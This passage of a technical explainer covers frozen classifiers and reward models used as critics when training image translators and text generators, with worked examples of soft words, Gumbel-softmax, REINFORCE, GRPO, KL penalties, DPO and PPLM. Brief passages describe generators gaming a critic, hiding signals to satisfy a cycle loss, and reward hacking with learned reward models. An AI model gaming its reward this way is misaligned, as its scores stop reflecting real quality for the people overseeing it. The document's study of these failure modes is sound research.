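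The score can also disagree with human judgment. Isola and colleagues compared a discriminator that examines small patches of the image with one that examines the whole image. They describe the resulting photos as visually similar, yet the FCN scores were 66% for the patch discriminator and 42% for the whole-image one. We can't tell from the score alone whether the FCN picked up faults that people overlook or was sensitive to details that don't matter.

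### A fixed function inside the loss

In the same year, Taigman, Polyak and Wolf (2016), in *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Image Generation*, put a fixed network into the training itself. Their Domain Transfer Network learns from unpaired images, for example to turn photographed house numbers (from a dataset called SVHN) into handwritten digits like those in the MNIST dataset. The main requirement is that a given function f should have the same output before and after translation. For the digits, f is a network that Taigman and colleagues had trained to recognise house numbers. They took its output from an internal layer, so f describes each image with 128 numbers instead of a single label. The constancy loss is

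L_const = sum of d( f(x), f(G(x)) ) over source images x

where G is the generator and d is the mean squared difference between the two lists. This is stricter than comparing labels, because two pictures of a 3 can get the same label and still differ in many of the 128 numbers.

The generator's full loss for digits is

L = adversarial loss + 15 × L_const + 15 × L_id

The identity term L_id penalises the generator for changing an image that is already a handwritten digit. Zhu and colleagues later borrowed it for CycleGAN. The generator also contains f. It computes f(x) first, and a trainable network then draws the new digit from those 128 numbers.

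To grade the translations, Taigman and colleagues trained a separate MNIST classifier, which was 99.4% accurate on real handwritten digits. They then measured how often it classified a translated digit as the number in the original photo.

| Version | Digits recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.66% |
| Without the identity term | 88.40% |
| Without the constancy term | 74.55% |
| Without either term | 5.28% |
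| Generator without f built in | 36.90% |
| Simple baseline: adversarial and constancy losses, no built-in f | 13.71% |
| Original photos, not translated | 40.06% |

The constancy term raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Accuracy was still fairly high without it, probably because the identity term trains the generator to turn f's description of a handwritten 3 back into a handwritten 3, and a photographed 3 has a similar description. Without either term, nothing ties the drawn digit to the photographed one, and accuracy fell to 5.28%, about half of what random guessing among ten digits would achieve. The generator could have scored this low by consistently swapping digits or by drawing the same uncommon digit almost every time, but the paper does not say which occurred.

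However, the constancy loss was far from sufficient, and in this experiment f was more useful as part of the generator than as a judge of its output. When the generator did not have f built in, accuracy fell to 36.90%, slightly worse than leaving the photos untranslated. The simple baseline, which is closest to a generator plus a fixed critic, was barely more accurate than guessing.

The network f helped this much even though it was only 76.08% accurate on the handwritten digits. It was about 95% accurate on the house numbers, so its descriptions of the source photos were mostly good. The generator needs only one way of drawing a 3 that f describes correctly, so it matters little if f fails on many of the other ways people write a 3.

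The network f does not help the generator preserve a class that f has never learned. When Taigman and colleagues removed all 3s from both sets of images used to train the generator, the separate classifier still recognised 60.02% of the translated 3s. This fell to 4.52% when they also removed the 3s from f's training data.

They also turned photos of faces into cartoon avatars, with f taken from the face-recognition network DeepFace. Giving the constancy loss a higher weight made f's outputs for the photo and the avatar match better, but added noise and distortions to the avatars. Some of the generator's changes evidently improved the match without improving the avatar, which is a mild form of gaming the critic.

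To avoid bias, the evaluation used a different face-recognition network from f. For each of 118 people, this network ranked 100,001 photos by similarity to the avatar, and only one was another photo of the same person. The median rank of that photo was 16 for the generated avatars and 16,311 for avatars that professional annotators had made by hand, so the likeness was not specific to f. But the annotators were limited to the options of an online avatar service, and both networks may respond to cues that people ignore, so the result doesn't show that a person would find the generated avatars a better likeness.

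### Label swapping and CyCADA

Swapped labels are especially harmful when the translations are used as training data. Suppose someone has labelled house numbers but only unlabelled handwritten digits. They can translate the house numbers into handwriting, keep the labels, and train a classifier on the result. If the translation turns 3s into 8s, the classifier learns to call an 8 a "3". Wilson and Cook (2018) describe this in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* as one class being "renamed" to another, and explain that it can happen because the mapping ignores the labels.

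Hoffman and colleagues designed CyCADA for this use. To CycleGAN's losses they add a semantic-consistency loss, which is the label-preservation check applied in both directions. With f_S for the frozen classifier, trained on the labelled source images, and p(x) for its most probable label for image x, the loss is

L_sem = average of CE( f_S(G(x)), p(x) ) over source images + average of CE( f_S(F(y)), p(y) ) over target images

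CE is the cross-entropy loss, G translates from source (here house numbers) to target (handwritten digits), and F translates back.

Both terms use the classifier trained on source images, although the first applies it to translated images in the target style and the second uses its predictions on real target images as labels. A classifier trained only on house numbers got 67.1% of MNIST digits right, so about a third of the labels in the second term would be wrong.

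Hoffman and colleagues tested each loss by leaving it out. Without the semantic loss, training on house numbers and handwritten digits diverged, and digits often changed identity at random. In their examples, the model turns a house number into a convincing handwritten version of the wrong digit, then turns that back into the correct house number. Without the cycle loss, images translated back no longer matched the originals. Some translations kept the right digit, but others still changed to a different one, which they attribute to a weak source classifier.

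The main text shows this only through a few examples and does not report how often digits flipped in either version. We can infer little about the semantic loss from the accuracy figures. A classifier trained on the translated house numbers got 70.3% of real handwritten digits right, only about 3 points more than one trained on the original photos. Accuracy rose much more, to 90.4%, when Hoffman and colleagues also aligned the classifier's internal features between the two domains.

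### From digits to street scenes

Hoffman and colleagues left the semantic loss out of CyCADA's street-scene experiments because the generators, the discriminators and a segmentation network did not fit into memory together. When they adapted a segmentation network from GTA V to Cityscapes, the share of pixels labelled correctly rose from 54.0% to 83.6%. That gain came from the other parts of the system, so the street-scene results provide no evidence that the semantic loss helps.

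*Sem-GAN* (Cherian and Sullivan, 2018) uses segmentation networks to train a street-scene translator. The paper shows a CycleGAN that turned trees into sky when it translated real street photos into simulated ones. Sem-GAN has one segmentation network for each domain. The target domain's network labels the translated image, and the loss compares those labels with the source image's labels. This amounts to using the FCN score as a training loss. It avoids CyCADA's problem of a classifier working outside its own domain, but requires labelled images from both domains, about 1,000 for Cityscapes.

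Cherian and Sullivan report FCN scores sometimes more than 20% better than CycleGAN's. Since the generator trained against a similar network, part of this gain may be specific to such networks. In a more independent test, segmentation models trained on the translated images had 4 to 6% better class overlap than earlier methods achieved.

Cherian and Sullivan also warn that segmentation networks trained on the generator's output can learn its errors, as Hu and colleagues' text classifier could. If the generator draws a person where the source image has a car, the network may learn to label people as cars, and the generator is then not penalized for the swap. They therefore trained these networks only on real images until they were accurate.

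In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Mobile Semantic Segmentation*, Toldo, Michieli and colleagues (2020) later applied CyCADA's form of the loss to street scenes, using a smaller segmentation network that fitted on a single graphics card. When they adapted this network from GTA V to Cityscapes, adding the semantic loss raised its class overlap on real photos from 39.1% to 40.7%. Overlap rose from 25.7% to 32.3% for traffic signs and from 69.7% to 74.6% for sky, but fell from 16.7% to 11.6% for riders and from 4.4% to 1.3% for trains. Before adaptation, the network recognised almost no riders or trains in real photos, so it may have been unreliable for checking those classes. But it was equally bad at recognising motorbikes, and their overlap improved.

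This only partly tests a frozen critic, because Toldo and colleagues froze the network for the first 20,000 of 80,000 training steps and then trained it with everything else. They warn that too much weight on the loss may cause artefacts because the network is imperfect. They gave the loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 20 for the cycle loss.

*Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) traces label swapping to differences in how common each class is in the source and target images. If the source images contain much more sky than the target images, a generator that has to match the target's overall mix of classes must turn some of the sky into something else. *Image Translation with Kernel Prediction Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still lists label swapping as a frequent fault of translators trained with discriminators.

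A related fault is the invention of objects, which StegoGAN was designed to prevent. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, translate daytime driving photos into night scenes. Real night photos are full of lights, so generators add headlights and traffic signals to empty background. Li and colleagues attach a segmentation network to a frozen image encoder from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and train the new part on real night photos. It then checks the parts of each translation where the source's annotations show no object:

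loss = average over background pixels of the sum of (probability of each object class)²

A background pixel that gets 0.8 for "traffic light" adds 0.64 to the sum, while one that gets 0.1 adds 0.01. The whole system, which includes a second loss that penalizes invented objects, improved object detection accuracy at night by 15.5%, and by 31.7% for classes such as traffic lights.

### What each loss can detect

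Suppose a generator turns every photographed 3 into a handwritten 8 and every photographed 8 into a handwritten 3, and the return generator reverses the swap and restores each photo exactly. The cycle loss is zero. But if the frozen classifier gives the label "3" a probability of 0.01 for the handwritten 8, the semantic loss for that image is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, which is very high.

Now suppose that every photographed 3 becomes the same handwritten 3, pixel for pixel. The classifier might give "3" a probability of 0.99, for a semantic loss of only about 0.01. But the return generator receives the same input for every 3, so it cannot restore the different photos, and the cycle loss is large.

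| What happens | Cycle loss | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3s and 8s change places, then change back | Zero | Large |
| Every 3 becomes one standard 3 | Large | Near zero |
| Every 3 becomes a standard 3 with a faint hidden trace of its photo | Near zero | Near zero |
| A handwritten 8 that the classifier takes for a 3 becomes a photographed 3, then returns as the same 8 | Zero | Near zero |

The cycle loss detects lost information but not a wrong meaning, and a hidden signal can satisfy it. The semantic loss detects a changed label but not other changes, such as in the slant of the digit or the colour of the house. Using both still misses errors like the one in the last row, where the translation makes the same mistake as the classifier. This case is realistic, because confusing 8s with 3s was a common mistake of Hoffman and colleagues' source classifier on handwritten digits.

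The two requirements have a similar form. With h for the frozen classifier's label, they are

full cycle: F(G(x)) = x

label check: h(G(x)) = h(x)

A label check is a partial cycle because it recovers only the source image's category from the translation, not the whole image. For ten digits, the category is at most 3.3 bits, while even a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image has 1,024 brightness values.

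The label check requires the translation to preserve much less information than the full cycle does, but it can reject translations that the full cycle accepts, such as one that swaps 3s and 8s. The return generator F trains together with G, so it can learn to turn those 8s back into 3s. The classifier h was trained on real digits and stays fixed, so it labels a 3 that G has turned into an 8 as an 8, and the check fails. The label information must therefore survive in a form that was fixed before G's training began.

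Hosseini-Asl, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Cyclic Adversarial Learning for Low Resource Domain Adaptation*, combine the two ideas and call the result relaxed cycle consistency. They translate an image to the other domain and back, then use a classifier to check whether the restored image still has the right label, so an image of a 3 may come back as a different 3. They argue that requiring exact reconstruction encourages the generator to leave images almost unchanged, especially when there are too few target images to train a good discriminator.

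However, the classifier sees only the restored image, so swapping 3s and 8s passes this check too. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues add a second loss, in which a classifier for the target domain labels the translation before it is converted back. This loss can expose a swap, but its classifier also trains on the translations with the source's labels, so it could learn the swap instead, as Cherian and Sullivan warned. In the supervised version of the method, correctly labelled target images counteract this, though one experiment had only ten for each digit.

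## How the classifier's error reaches the generator

A classifier's error can reach an image generator directly because the generator outputs pixel values. Making a pixel slightly darker changes the classifier's loss slightly, which gives training its gradient. A text generator outputs words, and a word like "good" can't be moved slightly toward "awful", so the error can't reach the generator directly in the same way.

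At each position, the generator gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. These steps are continuous, but the generator then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, which blocks the gradient. If training raises the score of "awful" slightly, its probability rises a little, but the drawn token usually stays the same, so the classifier's input and loss don't change. Occasionally the token changes and the loss jumps. In both cases, training has no gradient it can use to adjust the scores.

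Researchers work around this problem in four ways. They can give the classifier a blend of words instead of one word, treat its score for a finished text as a reward, use the classifier only to choose between finished texts, or keep the generator's weights fixed and adjust its activations while it generates text.

One small example, with invented numbers, can serve for several of these. A generator must complete "The service was ...", and the intended label is "negative". It gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.3 and "awful" 0.2. The frozen classifier has a weight of +2 for "good", 0 for "fine" and −2 for "awful", and computes

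P(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^weight)

This gives "negative" a probability of 0.12 for "good", 0.50 for "fine" and 0.88 for "awful".

### Soft words

Language models represent each word by a vector, a long list of numbers, and a classifier begins by looking up the vector for each word it receives. Hu and colleagues skip the draw and average the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

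soft word = sum over all words of p(word) × vector(word)

The soft word is an average that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can pass through it. The generator also takes the soft word as its input for the next position, so the gradient can reach back through the whole sentence.

In the example, the soft word has a weight of 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.6. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.35, and the loss is −ln 0.35 = 1.04. The gradient on each word's score is

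P(positive) × p(word) × (weight of the word − 0.6)

which comes to +0.45 for "good", −0.12 for "fine" and −0.34 for "awful". Training moves each score against its gradient, so "good" goes down and the other two go up. A step of size 1 would change the probabilities to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30 and lower the loss to 0.74. "Fine" gains although it is neutral, because it is less positive than the current average.

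A single pass through the classifier provides a correction for every word in the vocabulary, including words the generator would rarely draw. Lee and colleagues train their review rewriter this way and keep the classifier frozen.

### What a classifier makes of a mixture

The classifier learned from real text, which never contains a word that is half "good" and half "awful". In the example, that mixture has a weight of 0, the same as "fine", and a loss of 0.69. But a generator with those probabilities writes "good" half the time, with a loss of 2.13, and "awful" half the time, with a loss of 0.13, so its average loss is 1.13. With the original probabilities, the soft word has a loss of 1.04, while the words the generator would actually write have an average loss of 1.30. The soft loss can only be too low with a classifier this simple, but with a many-layered one it could be wrong in either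 direction.

Mixtures also don't preserve which words belong together. Suppose a generator is equally likely to write "not good" and "very bad", both negative. Its soft sentence is half "not" and half "very", followed by half "good" and half "bad". An equal mix of "not bad" and "very good", both positive, gives the same soft sentence.

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing all scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. They lower τ towards zero during training, which makes the largest probability approach 1. At τ = 0.1, the example's mixture is 99.4% "good", so the classifier receives something very close to a real word. But the gradient on "awful", the word the generator ought to learn, almost vanishes, shrinking from −0.34 to −0.004.

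Logeswaran, Lee and Bengio (2018), in *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls*, compared training on soft words with training on words the generator had drawn, using the task of reversing the sentiment of Yelp restaurant reviews. A separate classifier measured sentiment. To measure how much content was preserved, they reversed each review's sentiment, reversed it back, and compared the result with the original using BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, and BLEU-4, which also counts matching sequences of up to four words. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better.

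| Training on | Target sentiment reached | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn words | 90.50% | 53.0 | 7.5 | 133 |
| Soft words | 92.33% | 43.6 | 3.1 | 137 |

Soft words gave slightly better sentiment and much worse content. Logeswaran and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. During training, a generator that uses soft words receives mixtures as its own earlier output, but after training it receives real words. They had lowered the temperature to 0.01 by the end of training, when each mixture must have been close to a single word, but this evidently did not remove the difference.

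The critic in this experiment is a discriminator that trains alongside the generator and reads the generator's internal states, not its words, so the experiment doesn't directly test a frozen classifier. The internal states are continuous even though the words are discrete, so the version with sampled words can still pass back a gradient.

### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimates

A soft word is the same average every time, whereas real generation is random. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, found a way to keep the randomness and the gradient. For each word, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g = −ln(−ln u). Adding g to the logarithm of each word's probability and picking the largest total is equivalent to an ordinary random draw. They then replace "picking the largest" with a softmax:

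share of word i = exp((ln pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / sum of the same expression over all words

The noise does not depend on the generator, so each word's share of the mixture varies smoothly with the generator's probabilities. Suppose the noise is 0.1 for "good", 0.5 for "fine" and 1.6 for "awful". At τ = 1, the mixture is 27% "good", 24% "fine" and 49% "awful". At τ = 0.1, it is 99.6% "awful". The dominant word changes with the noise, so over many draws at low τ, the classifier receives mixtures dominated by each word roughly in proportion to the generator's probabilities.

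The temperature again involves a trade-off. At a low temperature the samples look like real words, but the gradients vary a lot from draw to draw. At a high temperature the gradients are steady, but they apply to mixtures of words. *Beyond ReinMax*, a 2026 paper on the version that uses real words (described next), still presents the choice as one between bias and variance. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it gradually. Lee and colleagues also tried Gumbel-softmax, but found plain soft words more suitable for their task.

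A straight-through estimate gives the classifier a real word but computes the gradient as if it had received the mixture. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea, which predates its use in text, to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that the estimate is biased. The estimate has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this isn't guaranteed when the gradient passes through several layers.

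The example shows the bias in the straight-through gradient. If the generator draws "good", the loss is 2.13, and the gradient is +0.62 for "good", −0.16 for "fine" and −0.46 for "awful". If it draws "awful", the gradients are much smaller because the classifier's loss is already low. Averaged over many draws, the straight-through gradients are +0.43, −0.11 and −0.32, while the exact gradient of the average loss is +0.42, −0.18 and −0.23. The estimate has the right sign for all three words, but its magnitude is too large for "awful" and too small for "fine".

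Jang and colleagues tested the estimators on networks that predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, using random choices among ten options. The loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, 59.7 with its straight-through version, and 73.1 with REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method described below. But Hu and colleagues' vocabulary has 16,000 words, and Logeswaran and colleagues warn that soft approximations get worse as vocabularies grow.

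*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) compares plain mixtures with straight-through estimates in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in many positions at a time. A frozen reward model gives a text a single score for quality, and its gradients adjust the word probabilities before each step. The two methods were compared on three sets of prompts by the reward of the best of four texts. At a cautious sampling temperature of 0.1, straight-through estimates scored higher on all three sets, for instance 2.95 to 2.19 on RewardBench-2. At 0.7, mixtures scored higher on all three, with 3.95 to 3.62 on RewardBench-2.

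So neither input is better in general. Tejaswi and colleagues explain this with two distances. The reward model's score is unreliable when the mixture is far from every real word vector, and the gradient is inaccurate when the drawn word is far from the mixture that carries it. Both distances grow when the generator is unsure. Their method blends the two inputs, using mostly the mixture where the generator is confident and mostly the drawn word where it is not. It came first in five of the six comparisons, though often by less than the margin of error, and the same reward model that had guided the text also scored it.

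### When the two models divide text differently

Mixing vectors requires the classifier to have a vector for each of the generator's tokens. Different models use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If the generator's tokeniser keeps "horrible" as one token and the classifier's splits it into "horr" and "ible", the classifier has no vector for the generator's token.

Many researchers choose two models with the same tokeniser. Tejaswi and colleagues also tried pairs whose vocabularies overlapped by only 45% and 55%. They set the vector of every unmatched token to zero, so only matched tokens contributed to the gradient. Guidance still helped. With the 55% overlap, the best of four texts on RewardBench-2 scored 6.40, against 5.34 without guidance. When they trained on guided texts, the largest gain on one set of prompts was 0.52 with mismatched tokenisers and 0.90 with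 matching ones, though these figures come from different generators.

A mismatch between tokenisers doesn't matter if the classifier reads finished text, because it can apply its own tokeniser. It causes a milder problem when the feedback concerns particular phrases. *Text2Grad* (2025) has one model quote the phrases it judges, finds each quotation's character positions in the text, and looks up which of the generator's tokens cover them. Where the boundaries don't match, the affected tokens get a reward of zero, so the generator loses that feedback but isn't misled.

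### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the classifier at all. The generator, which this literature calls the policy, writes a whole text, the classifier scores it, and training makes the text more likely in proportion to the score. The classic version is REINFORCE:

gradient of the average reward = average over sampled texts of reward(text) × gradient of ln p(text)

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the generator can compute the gradient of each. The reward only multiplies the resulting gradient, so it can come from any source, including a person or a program that runs tests.

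With P(negative) as the reward, the example's average reward is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.39. The gradient on each word's score, averaged over all draws, is p(word) × (reward of the word − 0.39). The table shows this alongside the earlier results.

| Method | "good" | "fine" | "awful" | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft words (loss) | +0.45 | −0.12 | −0.34 | subtracts the gradient |
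| Straight-through, average (loss) | +0.43 | −0.11 | −0.32 | subtracts the gradient |
| Policy gradient, average (reward) | −0.13 | +0.03 | +0.10 | adds the gradient |

The signs are opposite because training minimizes the loss but maximizes the reward. It subtracts +0.45 from the score of "good" to reduce the loss, and adds −0.13 to it to increase the reward. Both updates lower that score and raise the scores of the other two words. The numbers are smaller for the policy gradient mainly because the reward is a probability rather than a logarithm.

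Training can't average over every possible text, so it relies on a few samples, and a single sample can update the generator in the wrong direction. If the generator draws "good", the reward is 0.12, which is low but still positive, so REINFORCE makes "good" more likely. Only draws of other words with larger rewards correct this.

To reduce the noise, training subtracts a baseline, which is a typical reward, from each reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.39, drawing "good" now counts as −0.27 and immediately makes "good" less likely. The average gradient stays the same because the subtracted constant cancels out over all draws, but the standard deviation of the estimate for "good" falls from 0.20 to 0.07.

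Noise is a much bigger problem for full texts than for one word. *Judge the Judges* (2019), which evaluates systems that write online reviews, notes that the variance of the policy gradient grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (2023) measured the variance on a simple problem whose exact gradient is known. The variance for REINFORCE started at about 0.01 and fell to about 0.0001, while for Gumbel-softmax it stayed around 0.000001. However, an estimate with low variance can still be biased, and so wrong by the same amount every time.

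In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) tested the two approaches on film-review text with a requested sentiment. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax reached an average test reward of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for REINFORCE and 0.51 for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used refinement of REINFORCE. The spread was above 0.3 for each method, so individual results overlapped heavily.

### Comparing texts within a group

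PPO gets its baseline from a second network that predicts how much reward to expect. As *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) points out, this network is usually about as large as the generator. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The generator writes several texts for the same prompt, and each text's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

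advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four rewrites of a review get rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.27, so the advantages are about +1.5, +0.4, −0.7 and −1.1. Training makes the first two rewrites more likely and the last two less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the noise of an imperfect classifier. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, nearly as large as before, although the differences may be no more than noise. If all four rewards are equal, the group provides no training signal.

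GRPO also limits how much the generator learns from one batch of texts. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the updated generator to its probability when the text was written, and clips this ratio to a narrow range. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, making a token in a good text more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't improve the training objective any further.

### The KL penalty

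A generator that follows only the classifier's reward may abandon ordinary language to get it. Most recipes therefore keep a frozen copy of the generator from before training, called the reference model, and charge a cost for moving away from it. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one position is

KL = sum over words of p(word) × ln( p(word) / p_ref(word) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. In the example, it is 0.06 when the probabilities move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, and 1.48 when they move instead to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98.

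A coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two places to put the penalty. The older practice subtracts it from the reward, so the generator maximises reward − β × KL. GRPO usually adds β × KL to the loss instead, which keeps the penalty out of the comparison between texts.

The penalty discourages changes to the generator but does not rule them out. With β = 0.04, writing "awful" 98% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.06 in the example but raises the average reward by 0.48, so training would still favor it. Only a much larger β would prevent this, and it would also hold back real improvements.

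Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is needed. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without it when the reward came only at the end of the text, and errors increased during training. The penalty there measured the distance from the generator that had written the latest samples, because the models were trained from scratch and had no reference model. *KDRL* (2025), which trains reasoning models, drops the penalty to improve performance, as several earlier recipes did. The penalty may matter less when the reward checks whether an answer is right than when it comes from a sentiment classifier, because there are fewer ways to score well with bad text.

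### Which words earned the reward

GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage. If a 300-token report is good except for one false statement, training pushes the probabilities of all 300 tokens in the same direction. The updates to tokens that appear equally often in good and bad texts should cancel out, but only over many samples.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, combine the policy gradient with a straight-through estimate to share out the credit. The generator writes a text, and a frozen reward model scores it as usual. One backward pass through the reward model then estimates, for each token, a value d that is positive if making the token more likely would raise the reward. With A for the text's advantage, T for the number of tokens and τ for a temperature, each token gets

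token advantage = A × T × softmax(A × d / τ)

where the softmax runs over the tokens of the text. Take a three-token text with A = 1, τ = 1 and values of 1, 0 and 0 for d. The tokens' advantages are 1.73, 0.64 and 0.64, so the helpful token gets most of the reinforcement and the average stays at 1. With A = −1, they are −0.47, −1.27 and −1.27, and the helpful token gets less of the blame. In one real case, a response had guessed a search engine from too few clues, and the method concentrated the suppression on the word "Google".

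On a 14-billion-parameter base model that had been only lightly fine-tuned, token weighting raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to reference answers from 37.4% with GRPO to 49.6%. When Hu, Zhu and colleagues shuffled the same weights among the tokens, the share was only 32.6%, so the gain depended on weighting the right tokens. On the instruction-trained version of the model, the share rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. The method needs matching tokenisers but adds only 6 to 9% to computing time. Some radiology systems take token weights from a medical classifier instead.

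A simpler method scores the text after each token and credits that token with the change in score. RED, a method of this kind, reached 13.2% in the same experiment, well below plain GRPO. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for unfinished ones may not mean much.

### Choosing among finished texts

Developers can also use the classifier without a gradient or reward formula. The generator produces several texts, the classifier ranks them, and the user gets the best one. Alternatively, developers add the best texts to the training data and train the generator to imitate them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) covers this as rejection sampling, alongside REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO.

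Selection can only choose among outputs the generator already produces. In the example, with four draws, the chance of at least one "awful" is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. If the probability of "awful" on each draw were 0.001 instead of 0.2, it would take about 690 draws to have an even chance of getting one.

Imitating the winners wastes what the losers could teach. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another method in Patel's survey, uses both. The classifier picks a preferred and a rejected text for the same prompt, and the loss is

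loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p/p_ref) for the preferred text − ln(p/p_ref) for the rejected text ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start, p equals p_ref, the bracket is zero, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. If the classifier prefers "awful" to "good" and training moves their probabilities from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.30 and 0.34, the loss falls to 0.65 with β = 0.1. The reference model appears in the formula, so DPO does not need a separate KL penalty. But a pair records only which text won. A classifier that preferred one text by 0.51 to 0.49 gives the same instruction as one that preferred it by 0.99 to 0.01.

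### Steering the generator as it writes

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, use a classifier's gradient but never change the generator's weights. Their method, PPLM, works on GPT-2, an early language model. While writing, GPT-2 stores internal activations for the text so far and uses them to choose the next token. PPLM adjusts this stored history H by adding a change ΔH, which starts at zero:

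ΔH ← ΔH + α × (gradient of ln P(target label)) / (size of the gradient)^γ

Here α sets the step size and γ the scaling. PPLM repeats the step 3 to 10 times for each token, then draws the token from the resulting probabilities. Activations are continuous, so the gradient can reach them. The sentiment classifier also needs information about the next token, which PPLM supplies with a soft word. Dathathri and colleagues considered REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax but expected both to converge more slowly.

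On their own, these steps quickly produce text that satisfies the classifier but is unrealistic. PPLM has two safeguards. One is a KL penalty, which here acts on each token as the model writes instead of on the weights. The other raises the steered and original probabilities each to a power and multiplies them, so a word to which GPT-2 gives a very low probability remains unlikely.

Dathathri and colleagues compared steering with selection and asked people to judge the results. For topics, they steered with word lists instead of a trained classifier.

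| Method | On the requested topic | Requested sentiment | Fluency in the sentiment test (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering | 46.9% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering, then best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Selection hardly helped with topics, because GPT-2 rarely writes about space or religion on its own. Negative sentences are common anyway, so selection worked as well as steering for sentiment, and the text was more fluent. The two methods work well together, since steering makes good candidates more common and selection discards the failures.

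Steering must be repeated for every text and takes several backward passes per token, but it requires no training of the generator, and users can adjust its strength or turn it off. More recent work steers whole answers at once. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) represents a complete response as continuous vectors, moves them along the reward model's gradient, and converts them to words only at the end. The result may be something the original model would not have written, which allows larger improvements but removes the safeguard of staying close to that model's output.

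Tejaswi and colleagues had the generator write texts under the reward model's guidance, then trained it to produce such texts without guidance. For the same number of training steps, this raised the reward by up to 70% more than a version of GRPO for diffusion models. Passing gradients through the reward model is slow, so the method was faster in actual time in only one of four settings. The same reward model guided the training and provided these scores, and an outside judge's ratings fell when there were too many guidance steps.

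### What language-model training uses now

Policy gradients are the most common form of reinforcement learning for language models after their initial training, according to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*. PPO was the most popular method at first, but by October 2025 *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization* described GRPO as the method behind most new work of this kind. Hu, Zhu and colleagues still start from GRPO a year later, and use the reward model's gradient only to divide credit.

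These methods prevailed despite their noisy gradients, probably because they only need the critic to return a number. It can use a different tokeniser or run on another computer, and the generator's developers don't have to keep the critic's internal calculations in memory. Soft words and Gumbel-softmax remain practical when the classifier is small and shares the generator's vocabulary, as in Lee and colleagues' rewriter.

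*Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization* describes a move from learned reward models, whose noisy scores make reward hacking more likely, to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. No such check exists for whether a review sounds negative or a report describes pneumonia, so a classifier still provides the reward for those tasks.

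## Classifier feedback in style transfer and summarisation

A frozen classifier measures only one property of a text, so researchers add terms to the loss or reward to preserve the others. A system that rewrites reviews needs terms that preserve their content. A summariser trained with an entailment classifier, which checks whether an article supports a summary, needs a term that keeps the summary informative, because the classifier does not measure whether the summary mentions anything important.

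### The usual losses in style transfer

Text style transfer means changing one attribute of a sentence, such as its sentiment or formality, while keeping the rest of its meaning. Pairs of sentences that differ only in style are scarce, so most systems learn from two unpaired collections, such as positive and negative reviews. The full loss of Lee and colleagues is typical:

loss = style loss + content loss + 0.5 × self-reconstruction loss + 0.5 × cycle loss

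The style loss is the frozen classifier's cross-entropy. For the self-reconstruction loss, the generator has to rewrite a negative review as a negative review, so the correct output is the input. This trains the generator to write proper sentences, but it also rewards copying. The cycle loss works as it does for images, except that it measures how improbable the original words are after the round trip instead of measuring pixel differences. The content loss is the squared distance between the generator's internal representations of the original and of the rewrite. Some systems, though not this one, add a fluency loss from a language model trained on text in the target style.

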